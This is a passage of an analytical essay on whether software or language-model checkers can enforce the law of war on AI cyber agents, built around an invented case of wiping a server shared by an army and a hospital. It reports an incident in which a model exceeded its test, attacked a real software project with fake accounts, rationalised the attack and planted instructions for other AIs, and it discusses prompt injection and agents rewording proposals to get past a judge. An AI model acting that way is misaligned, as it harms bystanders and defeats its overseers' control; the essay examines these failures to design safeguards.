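Defenders of automation can answer that people have no common unit either. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable protection*, tested legal and moral experts, military officers and laypeople. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, 289 academics from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers and 960 US citizens judged how much civilian harm would be legitimate in two wartime scenarios. Unlike the laypeople, the experts and officers responded well to the facts that ought to matter, but neither group came reasonably close to agreement. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American ones.

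The team had hoped that experts would supply the coefficient that converts military value into a permitted number of casualties, as p does in the Dutch formulas, but Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan said the experts couldn't.

These results undermine one common objection to a checker. If trained officers disagree widely about the same attack, software isn't defective merely because it disagrees with one of them. But a programmer can't learn from these results which number to use. A checker with a bad number would also repeat the same mistake in every strike, whereas different officers make different mistakes.

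Scholars have responded to this disagreement in different ways. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up to the study, suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which puts the character of the person deciding ahead of any formula. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute would focus on the process before an attack and the investigation after it. Cohen's approach suits an automated checker much better, since software can verify that staff estimated the harm, considered alternatives and recorded their reasons.

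A program might be able to learn the weights from past decisions instead, and the data probably exists. The ICRC's experts said that technologically advanced militaries usually document their targeting decisions. They disagreed about whether states should publish these records after a war, but A's own programmers would not need them to be published.

The records would show what commanders approved, which may not have been lawful. They may also omit what happened afterwards. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeter, told Defense Daily that without investigations on the ground, nobody checks the predicted deaths against the actual ones. Investigators who have judged a strike may have been harsher because they knew how it ended. Psychologists call this outcome bias, and Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise*, designed an experiment to look for it in evaluations of military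 decisions. Court judgments avoid some of these problems, but the ICRC found too few on disproportionate attacks to give concrete guidance.

Weights learned in one war may also not suit another, because destroying the same model of tank can bring a large advantage in one conflict and almost none in another. Learned weights would therefore be most useful for finding outliers. The checker could escalate any proposal that accepted more harm for less gain than nearly all of the attacks A had approved in the same war. That would help keep A consistent, but if A's commanders had been too permissive from the start, the checker would be too permissive as well.

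### Changing one fact at a time

In March 2017 a US aircraft bombed a building in Mosul to kill two snipers. The bomb also set off explosives that the Islamic State group had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. The investigating officer concluded that the commander had not known so many civilians were inside, and would not have approved the strike if he had. On that finding, knowing about the civilians would have changed the decision even though the target, the bomb and the law stayed the same.

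A single fact, whether the hospital's software has a backup, can likewise decide the server case. Suppose the agent cannot separate the fuel schedule from the blood software, so it can only wipe the whole disk, and A's lawyers treat the wipe as an attack. In the invented figures used earlier, the wipe delays fuel by 6 hours, the hospital can manage on paper for 12, and restoring its software takes 8 hours with a backup or 30 without one.

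| | B's units hold two days' fuel | B's units are nearly out of fuel on the eve of an offensive |
|---|---|---|
| **No backup** | Deny: 18 hours of danger to patients, for a delay that B can absorb | Escalate: patients may die, but the delay could disrupt the offensive |
| **Working backup** | Escalate: little harm, but perhaps no definite advantage | Allow, if the wipe passes every other test |

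The wording of the rule is the same in all four cases, but the result depends on whether there is a backup and whether there is an offensive. With neither, the attack is clearly excessive. With an offensive but no backup, the harm to patients is the same but A gains much more, and reasonable commanders could disagree. With a backup but no offensive, the main question is whether the server meets the definition of a military objective at all, rather than proportionality. With both, the wipe probably passes.

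The backup also raises a legal question that the table does not show. The ICRC's experts discussed a power station that supplies an enemy command post and local hospitals. They generally counted the effect on the hospitals, as the US manual does. One expert added that the effect still counts when the attacker cannot estimate it precisely, for example because a hospital has a week's fuel for its generators and nobody knows whether more will arrive. Most experts thought an attacker could not make a disproportionate attack lawful by expecting somebody to repair the damage afterwards. Repair by the enemy seemed especially unpredictable to them.

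A backup is like the generator in that it exists before the attack, and like the repair in that it protects patients only if staff restore it afterwards. On a strict view, A might have to ignore the backup, which would change both cells in the bottom row. A backup of the whole disk might also let B's army recover its fuel schedule, which would reduce A's gain.

An encoder could write all this into the checker, and it would work until a fact that wasn't encoded mattered. Suppose a motorway crash fills the hospital with injured people an hour before the wipe. Staff can no longer manage on paper, and *allow* becomes much harder to defend, but the table has no cell for a crash.

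A's lawyers could still test whether changing the facts moves the verdict in the right direction. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, an earlier experiment by Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon with 331 legal experts, found that judgements about targeted killings respond to the legally relevant facts. Losing the backup should never turn *deny* into *allow*, and a larger advantage should never turn *allow* into *deny*. Testers can check this without knowing exactly where the line between the two lies. Such a test would have exposed the reversed inequality in the Dutch model.

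### If the verdict were always right

Shany and Shereshevsky point out that critics of autonomous weapons cannot rule out that AI will one day comply with IHL. Some objections would apply even if a future checker gave the right verdict in every version of the server case.

Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, treat modern warfare as an exercise of executive power over individuals and argue that it should therefore meet basic requirements of administrative law, above all the duty to exercise proper discretion. English courts apply a similar idea to ordinary officials, who can act unlawfully by following a fixed policy without considering whether a case is an exception. On this view, a general who approves a formula in advance has not exercised discretion over a patient whom it later endangers.

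*Programmed to Obey* (2025) makes a different argument, based on the fact that IHL permits force against lawful targets but does not require it. A person can therefore hold back from a lawful attack. An officer who reads that the hospital has 40 transfusions scheduled for the morning might call off a lawful wipe, or postpone it until the afternoon. A's government could write some of this restraint into its rules of engagement, but only for situations it had thought of.

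It is unclear how much of this is already law. The US *Law of War Manual* says that the duties of distinction and proportionality fall on persons, not weapons, but that doesn't settle whether a person may fulfil them by approving software beforehand. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that existing IHL applies to autonomous weapons, but that states have not agreed on a dedicated protocol. In November 2026, the parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC had wanted an immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty, which 163 states had supported at the UN the month before.

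The best reply is that human judgement enters a weapon system at many points before the final decision. Mitt Regan argues this in an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Regan on AI-Enabled Weapons and the Law of War* (2026). His example is the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. People made the final decision, but they used an interface with known faults that nobody had corrected. Having people make that decision did not ensure a lawful result, so compliance depends on how the people, machines and procedures work together.

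Regan's argument succeeds against the view that a human signature is enough. It doesn't fully answer Lieblich and Benvenisti, because the people who design and approve a system still decide before they know the individual case.

The objection is also much weaker against *deny* than against *allow*. IHL does not oblige A to attack, so software that blocks a wipe exercises no power over B's patients, although wrongly blocking one may get A's soldiers killed. If *allow* means only that the checker found no legal obstacle, a commander can still refuse. But if A's agent acts as soon as it receives *allow*, nobody considers the patients at the time.

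### What each argument proves

Open texture means that no finite list of conditions written in advance can give the right verdict in every future case. A can manage without such a list if its checker handles familiar cases and recognises when a case is unfamiliar.

Standards such as "feasible" make legal rules harder to encode accurately, but they don't rule out encoding. A's government can replace "feasible" with conditions that a computer can test, though the resulting checks will raise false alarms and miss violations.

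No one can derive the right exchange rate between lives and fuel from the treaty, because it contains no common unit for the two. A's government could still choose a rate, or set a range within which a person decides, leaving cases outside it to the checker. But the checker would then be enforcing A's policy, which other states could reasonably reject as a reading of the law.

The argument from authority is about legitimacy, so greater accuracy would not answer it. A could meet it by requiring a person to decide after every *allow* result. Otherwise, A would have to persuade other states that the people who approved the rules had already exercised enough judgement.

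## Can a language model supply the missing judgement?

An encoded rule about tanks would wrongly classify the tank in the town square's war memorial as a military target. A language model could instead apply the treaty's definition of a military objective to a description of the tank, including its plinth and plaque, and conclude that it contributes nothing to military action. Nobody would have to define "tank" or list the exceptions beforehand. In the server case, the model would take A's legal manual, the orders in force, the agent's proposal and the evidence from the disk as ordinary text, and return a verdict with reasons.

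Using a language model to judge each case as it arises would meet Hart's objection to settling cases in advance. It would help less with proportionality, because how the model weighed patients against fuel would depend on its training text rather than on a government's decision. It also would not answer the argument that an accountable person has to decide.

### Three ways to use a model

In the simplest arrangement, the model judges alone. It can consider any fact that someone describes to it, such as the motorway crash that fills the hospital an hour before the wipe. But its single answer combines a reading of the law, a view of the facts and a weighing of harm, so a lawyer who disagrees may not be able to tell which of the three went wrong.

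Alternatively, the model can fill in predicates for a logic program. Lawyers write the structure of the rule, and the model answers each condition from the evidence:

```
use(server, army_fuel)           yes       schedule opened this morning
serves(server, hospital)         yes       blood-stock program running
feasible(delete_schedule_only)   unknown   files share one database
```

The program combines these answers and escalates the full wipe. An officer can see that the verdict depends on whether the agent can separate the files. If the lawyers have checked the code, the program won't omit an exception or reverse a presumption. The lawyers still have to choose the conditions, but they no longer have to define each one exactly. If no condition covers a sudden rush of patients, the model has nowhere to report the crash. The checker could include an open question about whether anything else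 in the case might matter legally, and send any substantial answer to a person.

Several models can also vote on the whole verdict or on each predicate, which reduces errors if the models make different mistakes. But a majority vote can also decide legal questions that shouldn't be left to models. For example, if two out of three models treat data as an object, the system applies that legal position even though the United States has not publicly taken one. It would be safer to escalate when the models disagree.

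### Models as commanders

Two studies put language models in charge of military forces and counted their unlawful choices. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. The scenarios involve problems such as human shields, dual-use infrastructure and military targets beside protected buildings. In one, the model commands government forces defending a city and has to write a detailed plan.

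Three military law experts broke the legal principles down into checklists. Three models (GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2) then applied the checklists to each plan and decided by majority vote. The compliance score measures how often plans respected a legal constraint when one applied. Another score measures how many of the constraints the model mentioned.

| Model | Compliance | Scenarios refused | Constraints mentioned |
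|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 2.9% | 75.4% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 0.7% | 30.2% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 1.5% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 1.5% | 25.4% |

The three voting models were also among the nine tested, so each helped grade its own answers. That could have affected the ranking of the top models, but it can hardly explain the gap between the large models and the three small ones. The small models matter because they can run on a laptop in the field, but they sometimes authorised strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. Compressing Llama-3.2-3B further, to 4-bit precision, cut its compliance to 7.5%, and it still took about 17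 seconds per decision.

Refusals were a poor measure of the models' legal skill. The three closed commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from post-Soviet Eurasia, even though the violence there was comparable. A refusal does not indicate whether the action is lawful, so a checker should treat it as *escalate*.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, which newer models have since replaced. In each crisis one model played six countries for 14 turns, and each country chose three actions per turn from a menu of 30. Five of the 30 were strikes on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. LLaMA-3.1 chose at least one of these strikes in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in about a sixth.

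LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, only about 1.4% of the 252 choices in each. But an agent working its way through a network also makes many choices, and one bad choice can be enough to break the law. The choices also became more harmful as the crises went on. The average civilian toll that Drinkall assigned to each strike on a dual-use or civilian target rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test with only one decision would not detect this increase.

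The set-up may have encouraged violence, since half of the available actions were strikes. Drinkall also had no human players for comparison, so the results don't show whether officers would have done better.

Both studies mainly test how models act as commanders. A commander has to invent a plan, pursue a goal and remember the law at the same time, whereas a checker assesses one finished proposal. A model might therefore be good at spotting faults in others' plans even if it plans badly itself, or too lenient with them even if its own plans are lawful.

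### Models as judges

*WARBENCH* also includes a small test of legal judgement, in which five models assessed 27 cases and Li and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with those of human experts. The models first judged the cases using the experts' checklists, then judged them again without them. The published results give the rates of agreement and false alarms but not of missed violations. The missed violations can be calculated, because the published percentages are possible only if 13 of the cases were lawful and 14 unlawful.

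| Average of five models | With checklists | Judging freely |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the experts | 88.9% | 71.1% |
| Lawful decisions wrongly condemned | 6.2% | 20.0% |
| Unlawful decisions wrongly cleared | 15.7% | 37.1% |

The bottom row matters most for a checker. When the models judged freely, they cleared more than a third of the unlawful decisions. With a checklist, Claude Opus 4.6 raised no false alarms but cleared two of the 14 unlawful decisions. Twenty-seven cases are too few to rank the models, but the difference between the two methods is large and appeared in all five models.

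This supports using a model to fill in predicates, because answering a checklist is nearly the same task. It is weaker evidence that a model can supply the missing judgement. The experts had already done much of the difficult work by turning proportionality into a defined comparison of expected advantage and anticipated harm, based on earlier cases. Experts also supplied the "correct" answers, and the checklist may have led the models to agree with them on points where other lawyers would not. In the earlier experiment on civilian harm, trained officers and academics disagreed widely.

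A fallible judge could still be useful. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals and 80 are unlawful, which is roughly Claude Opus 4.6's rate as a commander. A judge with the checklist error rates would stop 67 of them and let 13 through. It would also block about 57 of the 920 lawful proposals, so nearly half of its *deny* verdicts would be wrong. These figures assume that the agent's violations are no harder to spot than the ones in the test, which may be too optimistic.

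### What models fail to notice

The nine models in *WARBENCH* rank in the same order for compliance as for the share of constraints they mentioned. Li and colleagues infer that the models mostly broke rules they had not recognised, rather than rules they had recognised and ignored. The ranking alone can't prove this, because larger models tend to be better at both.

A test on another body of law found a similar weakness. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy et al., 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 on invented cases about the human right to water. The models picked the applicable treaty rule 72% to 77% of the time. They correctly identified the kind of failure or breach the case most clearly involved only 47% to 54% of the time on one version of the question and 60% to 71% on another. Overall, they scored 51% to 58%.

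The answer key was weak, so these scores don't measure legal ability precisely. Three of the nine scenarios had no expert ratings. Two people marked 40 of the models' suggested remedies as adequate or inadequate, and they agreed barely more often than by chance.

A model may also overlook people whom the prompt doesn't mention. Under a UN Security Council resolution, governments have made commitments on women, peace and security, including to consider how conflict affects women. *Women, Peace and Security Frameworks Must Apply to Defense AI* (Whelan and Frant, 2026) describes a test of three models on 13 conflict scenarios. The average score for applying these commitments was 0.65 out of 1 when the prompts named groups such as displaced women and female ex-combatants, but 0.08 when the prompts were as terse as ordinary field reports.

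Whelan and Frant are fellows of Our Secure Future, the group that ran the test, and the commitments are policy rather than IHL. A prompt that names displaced women contains part of the answer, so some of the drop was inevitable. But the result still matters for the server, because an agent's report might contain only "host runs fuel scheduler and two other services". A model given that report might leave the hospital's patients out of its answer.

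Better instructions helped considerably. In a separate comparison, an unmodified model earned a grade between C-minus and D. Its grade rose to B with detailed instructions on applying the commitments, and to A with access to countries' own action plans. In *WARBENCH*, letting five models reason at length before answering raised their compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Their written reasoning included steps such as checking whether a target was a protected site. A checker could likewise examine who depends on each machine and what happens to them if it stops.

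However, prompting can't supply facts that are missing from the evidence. When Li and colleagues removed more than 40% of the sentences from a scenario, the models tended to rely on simple facts such as troop numbers instead of asking for more information. Conflicting reports lowered decision quality more than missing information did. Claude Opus 4.6's score for tactical decisions fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when 40% of the sentences were missing, and to 0.48 when conflicting reports replaced 40% of the data. Models often followed one report and ignored the other. These scores measure tactics, not law, but a model that judged legality in the same way would give confident verdicts in cases it should escalate.

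### The attack on a real software project

An incident in July 2026 suggests that a model's conduct can differ from the judgement it gives when asked about that conduct. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case the model instead submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted.

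Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally limit the model's cyber abilities were off. In its first report, AISI urged caution in interpreting the incident because design choices in the test had contributed to it. AISI had no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

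AISI then replayed the situation by giving Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far and either letting it continue or asking whether going ahead would be harmful. According to The Indian Express's *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the model answered that attacking would be harmful, but it attacked when allowed to continue. Editing the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the attack rate.

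If the two kinds of answer can differ like this, an agent's ability to recognise harm is not enough to control its actions. A separate judge might help, even if it is a copy of the same model, because it would have no task to finish, would answer one question about the proposed action, and could block it. In these replays, a gate that blocked actions when the answer was "harmful" would have stopped many of the attacks.

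The experiment doesn't show that such a judge would be right about the law of war. Attacking a stranger's software is easy to recognise as harmful. In war, many lawful attacks are harmful too, so a judge that asked only whether an action would be harmful would block nearly everything A wanted to do. The judge would have to decide whether the harm to patients was excessive, and AISI's question did not test that. AISI also noted that its analysis covered only cybersecurity tests, and that models may behave differently when they think they are in a simulation.

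Behaviour also varied greatly between models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the transcript from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Choosing a different model as the agent might therefore prevent more attacks than adding a judge, though A would need to retest that choice with every new version.

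### Unstable answers

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Thais and colleagues report high variation between repeated runs, although the overall scores had margins of only one or two percentage points. Individual answers can change without moving an average much, but this variation still matters because a checker would use each answer to judge whether a particular action is lawful.

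The wording of a proposal can also affect the model's verdict. AISI found in April 2026 that the phrasing of a user's input changes how much a model tells users what they seem to want to hear (sycophancy). A proposal that opens with "we have confirmed that this server is military" might get a more favourable verdict than a neutral description of the same evidence.

An agent could exploit this without intending to. Suppose the judge wrongly allows a particular unlawful wipe one time in six (an invented figure). If the agent keeps rewording its proposal and submits it five times, the chance of at least one *allow* is about 60%:

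`1 − (5/6)⁵ ≈ 0.60`

Human officers are inconsistent too, but they would notice if they received the same request five times. The checker should use fixed wording for its questions and refuse a repeated proposal unless the action or the evidence has changed. It could also ask the model each question several times and escalate if the answers differ. Making the model deterministic would ensure that it gives the same answer to identical wording, but that answer could still be wrong.

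### Persuasive but false reasons

A model can write a fluent legal opinion in support of a wrong verdict. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 justified some attacks by wrongly concluding that its real targets were simulated. It never wrongly argued that a simulated target was real, according to The Indian Express. Random errors should have gone in both directions. AISI called the pattern motivated reasoning and found it more often in Mythos 5 than in Anthropic's less capable models.

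Reasons like these can mislead whoever reads them. Anthropic expected its internal systems to flag such behaviour immediately, but acknowledged that one of its AI monitors would probably have missed it. Similar monitors missed the PyPI incident when Anthropic tested them on it. This is another reason to show the judge the evidence but not the agent's argument.

The judge's reasons need checking too. If it writes that only B's army uses the server, ordinary software can search the connection log for the hospital's address. But a log can't show whether a two-hour delay to transfusions is minor, so an officer should decide that, and should see the facts before reading the model's opinion. AISI also cautioned that a model's written reasoning is not enough to establish what caused its actions, so an investigator should not assume that the judge returned *allow* for the reasons on file.

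Models still give better answers when they write out their reasons, as the gains in *WARBENCH* show. A checker can therefore let the model reason at length without treating those written reasons as evidence.

### Text planted by an adversary

A logic program reads a file as data, but a language model may read a sentence in the same file as an instruction. Security researchers call planting such sentences prompt injection. B could leave a note on its server telling any AI system that reads it to treat the machine as civilian and stop. Someone who wanted A to harm the hospital could leave the opposite instruction. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), which draws on the International AI Safety Report, puts the success rate of such attacks at about 50% when the attacker has ten attempts. Newer models may resist better, but B's intelligence services would be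 more determined than most attackers.

The instructions could come from A's own agent. CyberScoop reported that in the July incident, an agent put instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might read and follow them. An agent that treated the checker as an obstacle might similarly put instructions for it in a proposal.

Armies have always tried to deceive one another with false signals and dummy equipment, so being open to deception doesn't disqualify a model. But an injected instruction might make a model ignore the law altogether, whereas a dummy tank deceives an officer about one target. Having the model only fill in predicates limits the damage. If it can return only *yes*, *no* or *unknown* for `serves(server, hospital)`, it cannot make the program skip the proportionality test. It can still return a false *no*, so the checker should compare its answer with evidence that B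 could not easily alter, such as earlier intercepts of the server's traffic.

### Errors that judge and actor share

If the agent and the judge are copies of one model, both may overlook the blood software for the same reason. An agent that tries to follow the law will also have dropped the proposals it recognised as violations before the judge sees the rest. The remaining violations will be those that a similar model finds hard to spot, so the estimate of 13 missed violations in 1,000 proposals may be too low.

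Using models from different companies should help, but it doesn't guarantee different mistakes. In September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carries out unsanctioned attacks of the same general kind in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Developers train their models on much of the same text, so a common misreading of IHL could appear in all of them.

The benefit of voting depends on how independent the mistakes are. Suppose three judges each miss 16% of unlawful proposals and wrongly block 6% of lawful ones, about the averages with checklists. The checker allows a proposal only if all three agree:

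| | Independent mistakes | Identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful proposals allowed | 0.4% | 16% |
| Lawful proposals not allowed | 17% | 6% |

The three judges that marked *WARBENCH* agreed with one another in 87% of comparisons on the 27 cases. Given each judge's accuracy, they would have agreed in about 82% if their mistakes were independent. The difference is slight evidence that they shared some errors, but 27 cases are far too few to establish it.

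A's testers could measure the overlap directly by giving the agent and several candidate judges the same cases, including some that past agents got wrong. The best judge would catch the most mistakes by A's agent, and it may not be the model with the highest overall score. The judge could also work from different evidence than the agent. For example, the agent might report what it found on the disk while the judge reads a month of intercepted traffic that shows a hospital connecting to the server every morning.

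## Where would the checker sit, and what happens when it cannot decide?

A checker with its own evidence is useless if the agent can bypass it. The check could run inside the agent, at a gate between the agent and the network, at the planning stage, or at the company that supplies the model.

### Four places for a check

An agent could check itself if training or instructions made it refuse unlawful acts. It knows its whole plan, so it can drop an unlawful idea early without waiting for an outside answer. But this check fails whenever the agent's reasoning fails. Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project even though it said, when asked, that doing so would be harmful. A well-trained agent would still make fewer bad proposals for the other checks to stop.

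A gate sits between the agent and whatever it acts on, as the ethical governor did in 2009. It tests the actual command, which may differ from what the agent described in its plan. It works only if the agent has no way around it, so only the gate should hold the passwords. Its main weakness is a lack of context, so it also needs a history of the agent's earlier steps. It also has the least time to decide.

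There is some evidence for keeping the rules outside the model. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a study from Flinders University in Australia that placed ten models inside a layer of ordinary software with fixed rules. The layer cut the largest gap between the models' refusal rates from 95.9 percentage points to 21.9, and every model got better at refusing the right requests. But the layer handled answers to questions, and a follow-up study excluded agents from its recommendations.

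A check at the planning stage can take hours or days instead of seconds. Lawyers can look at the whole operation and compare wiping all of B's server with deleting only the fuel schedule. But they can judge only what they know at the time. If the agent discovers the hospital's blood software after it gets into the server, their approval will not have taken that software into account. A would therefore also want a gate to stop the agent when it departs from the plan or finds something the planners missed.

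The model's supplier can screen requests on its own computers. The supplier is outside the chain of command, so a commander in a hurry can't simply switch the check off, and one update can reach every unit that uses the model. But the supplier is unlikely to have A's classified orders or intelligence about the server. It might receive only an instruction to delete some files on a numbered machine.

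### What OpenAI's agreement provides

OpenAI agreed with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026 to deploy its models in classified settings. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's new name for the Defense Department, includes an excerpt from the contract. OpenAI lists three uses it will not support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

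The models run only in the cloud, not on drones or other devices in the field. OpenAI also runs the safety software, and writes that this arrangement will let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", including by "running and updating classifiers". A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, here presumably permitted and forbidden uses.

The published text doesn't specify whether a classifier would block a request, alert someone or only record it. The contract excerpt doesn't mention classifiers. OpenAI also says that staff with security clearances will be "in the loop", and that it could terminate the contract if the government broke its terms. Termination might deter future misuse, but it would come too late to protect B's hospital.

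The agreement also has little bearing on the server case. The excerpt allows "all lawful purposes" and contains no test for distinction or proportionality. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons excludes cyber capabilities, so the agreement's restriction might not cover an agent that wipes a server. A would still have to do the legal check itself.

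Suppliers and armed forces may also want different things from such a check. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon argued that a private contractor can't dictate how its tools are used for national security, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks*. The argument has some merit, because a company isn't responsible for how a war is conducted and could interrupt an operation. But whoever runs the check within the armed forces answers to people who want the operation to go ahead.

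A dispute about refusals shows this tension. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document in which the Pentagon asks OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the document was a draft, that it rejected the wording and that the final contract does not contain it. A government lawyer told Biddle's outlet, The Intercept, that the document was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation hours later.

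A request for fewer refusals can have a lawful purpose. In the *WARBENCH* tests, models refused scenarios from one region but accepted comparable ones from another, an inconsistency that helps nobody. But each refusal a supplier removes leaves more for A's own gate to catch.

### Orders with code attached

Blycha and colleagues propose a gate that applies signed orders, which they call the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). They designed it mainly for companies whose AI agents deal with one another, and they add a chapter on defence. Two companies have filed provisional patent applications on it, so there are commercial interests behind the proposal. In a military operation it would work roughly like this:

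1. The defence force registers the AI system, including the state of its model, and names an officer who is accountable for it.
2. A planner writes the operation order in the usual format and attaches clauses of code to its paragraphs. Each clause states a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice it requires.
3. An officer approves the plan and signs it cryptographically, which fixes the clauses and records who set them.
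4. Before each action, the gate confirms that the running system is the registered one and tests the action against the clauses.
5. The gate enforces the verdict and records the time, the verdict and the version of the clause it applied.

One paragraph of an order for the server might look like this (the contents are invented):

```
paragraph:  Disrupt army fuel scheduling. Spare medical services.
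condition:  target is the named server, and time is 01:00 to 04:00
permit:     delete files in the fuel-schedule folder
forbid:     every other change to the disk
notify:     the duty officer, after each deletion
```

The code confines the agent to one folder. The planner expects this to spare "medical services", but the code doesn't define that term or test whether the deletion spares them. Blycha and colleagues call this the paired method, because the code accompanies the text without having to restate it. In their example, an agent must act "as a good agent", and the attached code makes it call home five times a day for instructions on how many cinema tickets to buy, and buy none if nobody answers.

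They conclude that the usual objection, that nobody can write "reasonable" as code, applies only to methods whose code must restate the text. They are right, but the paired method avoids the objection by not testing reasonableness. An agent that makes its calls and buys the tickets it was told to buy gets an *allow*, and a person or a court decides afterwards whether it was a good agent. Deciding afterwards may be acceptable for cinema tickets, but it would not help a patient who needed blood that morning.

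An order can also name a "semantic evaluator" to compare the proposed act with the ordinary words of the paragraph before the act happens. The evaluator can be a person, a particular model or a combination. If the deletion satisfies the code but the evaluator doubts that it spares medical services, the gate can escalate. By default the evaluator's assessment is only advisory. A machine-learning component can make the gate stricter, but it can never turn *deny* into *allow*. If B planted instructions that fooled such a component, the component might block a lawful deletion or fail to raise a useful objection, but it could not authorise something the code forbids.

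AULA's gate can return *allow*, *deny*, *escalate* or *forward*. *Forward* sends the question to a central computer when the gate lacks some information, such as whether another unit has already disabled the fuel schedule. The central computer still has to allow, deny or escalate the action, so *forward* mainly adds a delay.

For the most serious actions, an order can require separate *allow* verdicts from a commander's gate and a legal officer's gate. Blycha and colleagues compare this to a bronze tally from the ancient Chinese state of Qin. A commander could mobilise 50 or more armoured troops only if his half of the tally matched the ruler's, except in an emergency signalled by beacon fires. Requiring two verdicts protects against one careless approval or one compromised gate, but less well against an outdated record that both officers use.

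### When the link drops

AULA's defence example is a fictional exercise in which an autonomous search-and-rescue drone flies over mountains. Four of the mission plan's six clauses run on dedicated hardware inside the drone, and the other two run on the central computer.

Before launch, the central computer sends the four clauses to the drone in a signed package. The drone's hardware tests every manoeuvre against them and blocks any they do not allow. It can do this without a radio link, which the planners expect to lose among the mountains. When the link returns, the drone sends back its record of verdicts, and the central computer checks that record against the other two clauses.

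If headquarters cancels the mission while the drone is out of contact, the cancellation also can't reach the drone until the link is restored. Until then, the drone's authority ends only when it reaches a limit set in the plan, such as a boundary or a time. Plans for other missions could also include clauses that limit the types of target.

The time limit is hard to choose. Suppose A gives its agent authority for four hours and loses contact after one, just as a new report shows that the hospital depends on the server. The agent could continue for three more hours under an order that A wants to cancel. A 30-minute limit would reduce that danger, but B could then stop any longer operation by cutting the link for half an hour.

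A sudden stop can also do harm. A drone whose authority expires in mid-air still has to land. If the agent's authority expires halfway through changing a database that the army and the hospital share, the blood records may be left unusable, even though finishing the change would have left them intact. The gate should therefore check that enough time remains for the whole operation before it allows the first irreversible step, and the order should specify a safe way to stop.

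The rescue drone avoids the hardest legal questions because it doesn't attack anyone. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. They also state that judgements of distinction and proportionality remain with the commander and the legal officer, and that the system would still need a weapons review.

AULA has not yet been validated empirically. Simulations are under way to compare the harm that agents cause with and without it, but the results are not yet out. The delay that the gate adds to each action has not been measured either, and it could make the gate too slow for a fast cyber operation.

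### What passing an order proves

AULA's military clauses mostly encode orders, which are much easier to check than the law behind them because their author can explain or rewrite them. It also doesn't matter how another government would interpret an order's time window, such as "01:00 to 04:00". Blycha and colleagues list scope boundaries, access permissions, value ceilings and expiry dates among the things that code can enforce exactly. The same inputs always produce the same verdict, so an investigator can run the test again. Rules of engagement have the same advantages, except where they depend on phrases such as "hostile intent".

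Passing the check shows only that the action stayed within limits somebody approved, not that the approval was lawful or rested on true facts. At Minab, a gate that compared the strike with the list of first-day targets would have returned *allow*.

An order can also omit something important. Blycha and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that runs an online business and misleads its customers about prices. It stays below its spending limit and deals only with approved companies, so clauses that limit only those two things do not stop it.

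The same could happen with the server. Suppose the planner didn't know that the fuel schedule also covers diesel for the hospital's generators. The agent deletes only the permitted files, within the permitted hours, and the hospital loses power a few days later. Every clause has worked as intended, but A has caused harm that nobody weighed.

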